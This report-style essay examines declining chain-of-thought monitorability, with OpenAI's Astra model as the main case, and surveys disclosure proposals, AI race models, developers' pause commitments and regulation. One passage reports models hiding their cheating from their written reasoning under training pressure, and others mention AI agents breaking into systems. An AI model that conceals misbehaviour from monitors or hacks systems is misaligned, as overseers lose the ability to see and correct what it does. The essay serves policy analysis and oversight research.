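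In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked at two rough indicators of poor monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Better initial training and some architecture changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over it. They concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

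The finding about reinforcement learning is less reassuring than OpenAI's results from a year earlier, which showed no meaningful loss of monitorability in two large training runs. The finding about architecture qualifies Pachocki's statement in September that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. That finding and his statement can both be true if architecture matters in general but OpenAI had used little recurrence in Astra.

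Better initial training is the hardest cause to address. Developers measure it by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) points out that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. Lower perplexity also accounts for much of a new model's improvement over the old one. A developer can stay competitive without using recurrent depth, but not for long without improving its models' predictions.

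Developers have also had trouble following the Forum's advice not to train chains of thought to look nice. *astra is hard to monitor* notes that Anthropic applied such pressure by accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document on the effects of this kind of training. In an experimental run with this pressure, the share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned in its chain of thought rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and there were more signs of cheating overall. In a similar run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The experiment was small and did not lead to a product, but it supports the Forum's advice.

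### Making the promise checkable

Nine days after the Astra report, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked developers to disclose enough for outsiders to judge such disputes. It would have each company do three things:

1. Report the opaque serial depth of its strongest models, with confirmation from an independent evaluator.
2. Share evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run tests of their own.
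3. Publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes that the company never intends to sell, because an unreadable architecture is easier to abandon before the company has built a product on it. Companies would also report roughly how much of their research goes into such architectures.

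Evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without necessarily seeing the designs. Redwood also suggests expressing a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. If Pachocki had compared Astra with a Gemma 3 model instead of GPT-4, anyone could have worked out what the figure meant.

One drawback, which Redwood admits, is that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Achiam objected during the Astra dispute that publicizing technical methods helps rivals catch up, and rivals would certainly be interested to learn that a leading model had five times the usual depth. But a company could disclose a model's depth without explaining how it had made the design work.

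Depth is also an imperfect measure. Redwood's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, is misleadingly high because the model performs long chains of very small calculations. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has unusually high depth for a reason Redwood finds somewhat concerning. A norm among American companies would not bind Moonshot. Depth also leaves out the effects of later training, which can make a shallow model hard to monitor. Redwood therefore suggests a second indicator. If a new method raises what a model can do without a chain of thought much faster than its overall ability, the developer should find out why.

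In *Suspicious Minds*, published in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal argument for readable reasoning. They contend that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and they cite the year's break-ins by AI agents. In the earlier example, a company choosing between an agent and a tool expects to pay $4 million a year for the agent's accidents under ordinary liability. If unreadable reasoning halves the chance of proving fault, it expects to pay $2 million. Under ordinary liability, the company would then save money by making its AI harder to investigate.

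Courts or legislatures could reverse that incentive by presuming fault when a developer chooses a design that destroys the evidence. Strict liability would also help, although victims would still have to show that the AI caused the harm.

### Could anyone have broken this norm?

People on both sides of the Astra dispute had co-written the 2025 warning (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Neither the warning nor the Forum's brief set a limit, so the two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI had honored the warning.

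Astra seems to comply with the Forum's wording. If its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, it still needs a chain of thought for long reasoning. Even a much deeper model might have complied, because the norm applies only when all else is equal, which is never the case when a new architecture saves money. OpenAI did worse on openness. The 2025 paper had asked developers to document such decisions, but the public first learned of this one from a leak, which did come before the model's release.

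The written norm was too imprecise for OpenAI to have broken it. But Hashim reports that some people thought no company should weaken monitorability at all for the sake of performance, because the first step makes the next one easier. OpenAI bent this stricter, unwritten norm by taking such a step, though apparently a small one.

The unwritten norm still had some effect, though it did not stop OpenAI from using recurrence. OpenAI said it had limited the recurrence so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible, and the public reaction was strong enough that its chief scientist released a technical figure within hours. The norm probably influenced how much recurrence OpenAI used, or at least how it had to defend the choice.

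A norm like this does little to prevent gradual change. If each new generation may be twice as deep as the last, five generations multiply depth by 32, though no single step seems to violate the norm. OpenAI says in its system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reached it.

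Developers could make the rule precise by agreeing, for example, not to exceed a depth of 17,000 on Redwood's scale, about that of the deepest open models. The 60-layer model described earlier has a depth of 5,160 per repetition, so the rule would allow three repetitions (15,480) but not four (20,640). An evaluator could calculate this before the developer spent anything on training.

A cap on depth would address only one cause of the decline. To address the others, developers would also have to agree on a minimum result, such as the share of serious misbehavior that a monitor must detect before they release a model. Such a rule would cover every cause, but it would be harder to apply. Developers would have to agree on the tests, and a monitor's detection rate is hard to measure when a model rarely misbehaves in them.

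Several OpenAI researchers called for shared standards after the Astra report. One of them, Micah Carroll, expected monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, since a company can't safely deploy a very capable model if it can't tell what the model is doing. Each developer therefore has its own reason to give up some efficiency to keep reasoning readable, whereas it has no similar reason to build boxed oracles. That may be enough to sustain a precise voluntary norm while latent reasoning offers modest savings. If the savings are close to tenfold, developers would need a mandate that also covered their foreign rivals.

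## A leading developer that pays the cost alone

If rivals won't keep their models' reasoning readable, a developer with a big enough lead could still do so by itself. In principle, it could adopt any uncompetitive design as long as its lead lasts.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

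Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

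s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e:

| Lead (Δ) | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When enmity is below 1, the leader can choose a safety level greater than its lead and still win, because the runner-up also fears a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to win, and winning that way would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win. If the runner-up ignored the danger and took no precautions, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2.

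### More rivals, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk before anyone knows who will lead. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. These are the risks when µ is 2, including the cases where teams know more:

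| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected lead, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. Here it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Information also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

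There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model is very simple. It has no customers, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. It is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the risk in any of them.

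### When the size of the disaster drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, is gloomier. In its model, two equal players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do all the mental work people can. Let V be the value of success, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the AI is safe, and D the loss that each player suffers in a disaster. The player who doesn't deploy gets a share S of the prize. Deploying first is worth

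(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the other player deploy is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. Each player prefers to deploy first when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100, and the loser gets nothing. The players race to deploy once V passes 12.5. But a player expects to gain from deploying only when V is above 37.5, and the two players together expect to gain only when it is above 62.5. If V is 25, a player that deploys first loses 10 on average, but it still deploys because it would lose 20 on average if its rival went first. Raising D to 1,000 moves a player's break-even point from 37.5 to 262.5, but the players still race once V passes 12.5.

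In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger disaster would make the race safer. A rival's success looks better when compared with a worse disaster, so enmity falls. If we ignore the cost of deploying, V = 100 and D = 100 correspond to an enmity of 0.5, and raising D to 900 lowers it to 0.1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead could then raise its safety from 20 percent to 100 percent. The models give different results because the runner-up in Armstrong's model can win only by taking more risk than the leader, whereas in the preemption model the risk is the same whoever deploys. The first assumption seems closer to a race in which one developer is clearly ahead, and the second to a race between equals.

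A lead also lets a developer be more cautious in the preemption model. If inspections reliably confirm that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. But near the end, a player that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would reduce that temptation. In the example, a 40 percent share would raise the trigger to 62.5.

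The model also implies that a larger potential disaster gives developers who trust themselves more than their rivals a reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, its trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25. The paper mentions the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI among those who have justified racing in roughly this way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

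Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic could revise the policy, but the promise did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet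 arisen". It still recommends strict protections for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix contains narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
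|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
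| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | Nothing specific |

The appendix leaves out the situation in the last row, which both race models suggest is the most dangerous. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

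The first promise resembles the leader's strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*, since Anthropic would spend its lead on safety until the lead ran out. But Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors, and companies keep their strongest models secret. Outsiders couldn't check what OpenAI said about Astra's architecture, and a rival's progress is probably no easier to check. Better information would help a developer with a long lead slow down with confidence, but in a close race it could prompt the runner-up to take more risks.

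### Six weeks

Anthropic did slow down alone later in the year. On November 30, CEO Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the first stage of training moved from November to January and that Anthropic wants other companies to follow. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

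He called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model for four months, Amodei said in October (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). Amodei has also said that Anthropic postponed some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring (quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

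*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the pause. This is weak evidence that delay costs a company little, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend and may have affected the price. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will not tolerate even a short pause.

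Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The comparison roughly indicates how much less delay a willing company will accept alone than under a law that binds everyone.

### What OpenAI has promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

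OpenAI's promise goes further than a pause because it would remove a competitor from the race. *Racing to the Precipice* describes encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce their number. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it can judge for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. In late 2026, it was still competing with Anthropic and Google.

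On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that "broader interventions are required". He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

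He gave no threshold at which OpenAI would stop. In the same essay, he said OpenAI was directing its research toward self-improving AI because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. These aims can conflict, since a company that holds off on scaling for long enough will fall behind. Still, OpenAI has made this kind of sacrifice at least once, when it paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

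### "Pacing the Frontier"

Amodei and Pachocki had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement published on July 28. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

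The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the companies wanted a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time. Anthropic had set similar conditions in June, saying that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed.

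Some people doubted that Anthropic meant it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The November delay is some evidence against this, but six weeks is a short time and Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". The statement and the later delays suggest that the leading companies will delay by weeks or a few months on their own, but want everyone bound before they delay longer.

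### A sacrifice by a company without the lead

A developer that isn't in the lead can still give up some performance for safety if the loss is small. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

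Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on this test (9.5 of 57.5 points). This is one of the few alignment taxes that a developer has measured on a commercial model. Even so, on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

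This is an easy case, because most customers don't buy a model to break into computers. Moonshot also had a special reason to act during training, because it published the weights in November and users can strip filters from a model they run themselves. The safety gain is modest, since a model that scores 81 percent can still be a capable hacker. A boxed oracle or a pure tool, by contrast, would give up abilities that customers want every day.

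### How long the leads are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the top of the market, so whichever is ahead probably leads by weeks or a few months. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, which roughly matches Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models can miss part of a lead.

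Computing power suggests a longer lead. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

It is possible to convert this into time. By the figures given earlier, the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold. Together they amount to a 15-fold annual gain. A developer that needs k times as much computation as its rival for the same result is then behind by

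12 × ln k / ln 15 months

| Disadvantage in computation (k) | Time behind |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2 weeks |
| 3 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 14 times | 12 months |

A 14-fold gap thus amounts to a lead of about a year. The real gap between models is smaller, perhaps because Chinese developers use several sites, rent chips abroad and learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The comparison also covers only two data centers. The best American developer probably leads the best Chinese one by a few months to a year, and its closest American rival by much less.

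### What a few months could pay for

The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind by keeping reasoning readable. If latent reasoning were only 1.1 times as efficient, refusing to use it would set a developer back about two weeks, less than Anthropic gave up in November. At three times the efficiency, the delay would be five months, enough to use up most leads. At ten times, it would be ten months, and an American leader that accepted that delay would almost certainly fall behind its American rivals.

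A leading developer can also box only its strongest model for a while, sell older ones as agents, and remain a leader. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and kept its position, which suggests that a company can do this for at least that long, though Mythos was not an oracle. Isolated testing and verified software around a model need little or no lead, because they take weeks of work or modest sums of money.

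A lead would do little for a company that sold only tools. Waiting for human approval becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI gets faster, so a fixed lead can't make up for it for long. Customers who want an agent would also prefer a rival's year-old agent to the leader's newest tool, at least for work made of many quick steps.

### Setting an example or buying time

Amodei's case for leading is that others will copy a leader's good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

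Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that races to the front to set an example makes others race as well. Since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence of leading is worth the extra speed. The objection is strong if the standards that spread are too low for the danger, as Mowshowitz believes. It is weaker if rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, which nobody can test.

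Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best test of Amodei's theory. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI notes that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic itself withdrew the most demanding part, the promise to pause whatever its rivals did. The parts that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without falling behind its rivals, such as tests, reports and published thresholds.

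A leader can therefore set an example with practices that barely reduce its competitiveness, while adopting a much less competitive design mostly gains time. That time may be useful. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, and 100 people working for six weeks would contribute about 12 person-years. If they find a more competitive way to keep models monitorable, rivals may adopt it for their own reasons, and the benefit will outlast the lead. Otherwise, the leader will face the same choice in January with its lead six weeks shorter.

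## What current AI rules require of a system's design

A developer that adopts a safer design alone uses up its lead, but a rule that also bound its rivals would slow them all. Several laws and agreements covered the leading AI developers at the end of 2026. They mostly required tests, written plans, reports and audits for whatever design the developer chose. None required a general-purpose model to be a boxed oracle, a tool that can't act, a verified system or a system with readable reasoning.

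| Rule | Main duty | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, or a recall |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Developers of very large models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
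| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Large developers | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor, have the board review both | Six companies that signed | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate", share alerts about serious incidents | Ten companies and six countries that signed | No legal penalty |

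### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer in California or Beijing has the same duties as a European one if it offers such a model in the EU.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but developers may use other methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,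 2025).

Under the code, a developer proposes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk and must reduce each serious risk to that level before going further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists possible safety measures, including filtering training data, releasing a model in stages and "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning". The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report.

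Readable reasoning is therefore one of several ways a developer could show that its model's risks are acceptable. The code sets no minimum level of monitorability, and a developer could give up readable reasoning completely if it showed acceptable risk in some other way. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin points out that the code turns this request into a filing with a regulator. The AI Office might thus learn of a change like the one in Astra without a leak.

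The Act comes closer to a design mandate for particular uses. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. An ordinary agent with a stop button could probably meet this requirement. For one use, however, the Act effectively requires tool AI. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The two-person rule is feasible because lawmakers could name the exact action that needs approval, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose agent.

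### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

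The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $1.5 billion.

A large developer also violates California's law if it fails to follow its own framework. This could give legal force to a voluntary design norm. If a company promised in its framework that no model would exceed a certain opaque serial depth, it would break the law by deploying a deeper one. But the company could change its framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

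New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Congress could override both laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to do so, which had not become law by July.

Even the laws' sponsors want AI companies to do more than the laws require. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not want an agreement between companies to replace legislation.

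### Promises in Washington and Paris

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), dated September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.

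The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies then accepted:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

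The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company can apparently write its own standards, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Two companies could therefore both satisfy their auditors even if one sold a model with readable reasoning and the other a model with latent reasoning.

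Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Journalists and investors can still check whether a company keeps a public promise with a date. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Those meetings could produce a shared design norm, but the accord doesn't require one.

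The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could decide that outside testing is not "appropriate" for its new model without clearly breaking its promise.

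### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can make a product less safe if it binds the wrong company.

In one economic model of AI regulation, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and chooses how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the AI for its field and can improve its safety and performance. The two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's AI, the specialist's product or both.

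In the paper's main example, investing in safety doesn't change the cost of performance, so safety can be considered alone. With the numbers scaled up and read as dollars, each point of safety in the finished product earns $1 million, which the companies split equally. A company that adds b points pays (b²/100) million dollars, so each extra point costs more than the last.

Without regulation, the specialist and the developer each stop at 25 points, because one more would cost the company adding it more than its $0.5 million share. The finished product has 50 points, and each company receives $25 million, spends $6.25 million and gains $18.75 million.

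Suppose a law now requires the specialist's product, which already has 50 points, to have at least 40. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 40 by itself before it can sell anything. The developer receives $20 million and spends nothing, which is better than $18.75 million. The specialist receives $20 million and spends $16 million. The product ends up with 40 points instead of 50.

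The developer gains from this switch whenever half the required level is above 18.75. Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 therefore backfires, and a lower one changes nothing. Other rules work better:

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Finished product | Developer's gain ($ million) | Specialist's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
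| 40 for the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 60 for the specialist | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 | −6 |
| 40 for the developer | 40 | 25 | 65 | 16.5 | 26.25 |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the specialist | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

In the third row, the specialist stays in business only because it also earns $18.75 million from performance. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have achieved this simply by promising to, because once the developer had added 50 points, the specialist would do better by adding only 25. With the law in place, each company can rely on the other to do its part.

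Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule will backfire whenever costs follow this kind of formula and the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. A minimum requirement that applies only to the developer never backfires. This is mildly reassuring about the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the state laws, which bind developers. The greater danger is a low minimum for hospitals, banks or the companies that write their software, if the developer of the underlying model has no minimum to meet.

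The result matters less for an uncompetitive design, because a rule can backfire in this way only if it undercuts safety that the market already supplies. If nobody would sell a boxed oracle without a law, there is no such safety to undercut. The danger then is that too strict a law drives companies out of the market, which can also happen in the model.

### What competition among customers changes

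Tsoy found no such backfiring in a market model from October 2026. Competing customer firms in that model generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and gains partly by taking sales from its rivals.

Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), and doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under the formulas, if the firms provide the additional safety training themselves, their models end up with about 53 percent more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit. Although competition can strengthen the motive to invest in safety, having more rivals also reduces each firm's sales, and with them the value of avoiding accidents. As a result, each firm's model has about 17 percent less safety data with five firms in the market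 than with two.

The two models probably give different results for weak rules because the developer is paid differently in each. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has chosen its level of safety, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers can't charge them as much. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue even if it leaves the specialist with a large bill. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules can also backfire when the companies negotiate the shares, but in that version the companies negotiate before either has invested. If this explanation is right, making developers disclose how safe a model is before customers sign a contract would reduce the danger of weak rules backfiring. The reports California requires on new models may help a little.

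In both models, some safety measures earn back their cost. An agent that asks permission before every step may be safer, but customers who want speed will pay less for it. The models are therefore more useful for deciding which company a rule should apply to than for estimating the cost of a design mandate.

### Insurance, taxes and fines

Governments can also make unsafe designs more expensive and let developers choose. In the earlier example, a company can build an agent that earns $100 million a year before damages and causes $40 million in expected harm, or a tool that earns $70 million and causes $4 million. Under ordinary liability, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm, so it prefers the agent because it would keep $96 million after damages, compared with $69.6 million from the tool.

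Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for the risk in advance. If the company were liable for all the harm and had to insure against the full $4 billion an accident would cost, a fair premium would be $40 million for the agent and $4 million for the tool. The company would then earn $60 million from the agent or $66 million from the tool, so it would choose the tool. This works even if the company owns only $1 billion and could not have paid the full amount after an accident.

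An insurer can also inspect the company, set conditions or refuse to cover it. However, insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm most reliably for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers put little pressure on the company. It recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, encourages the leading developers to form a specialized insurer and stops companies from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

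Premiums have to reflect the difference between designs. If the insurer can't tell how much safer the tool is and charges $10 million for either product, the company will sell the agent. Insurance also covers only what courts would award. If victims can prove fault one time in ten, the fair premium for the agent is $4 million, and the company will still sell the agent despite the mandate.

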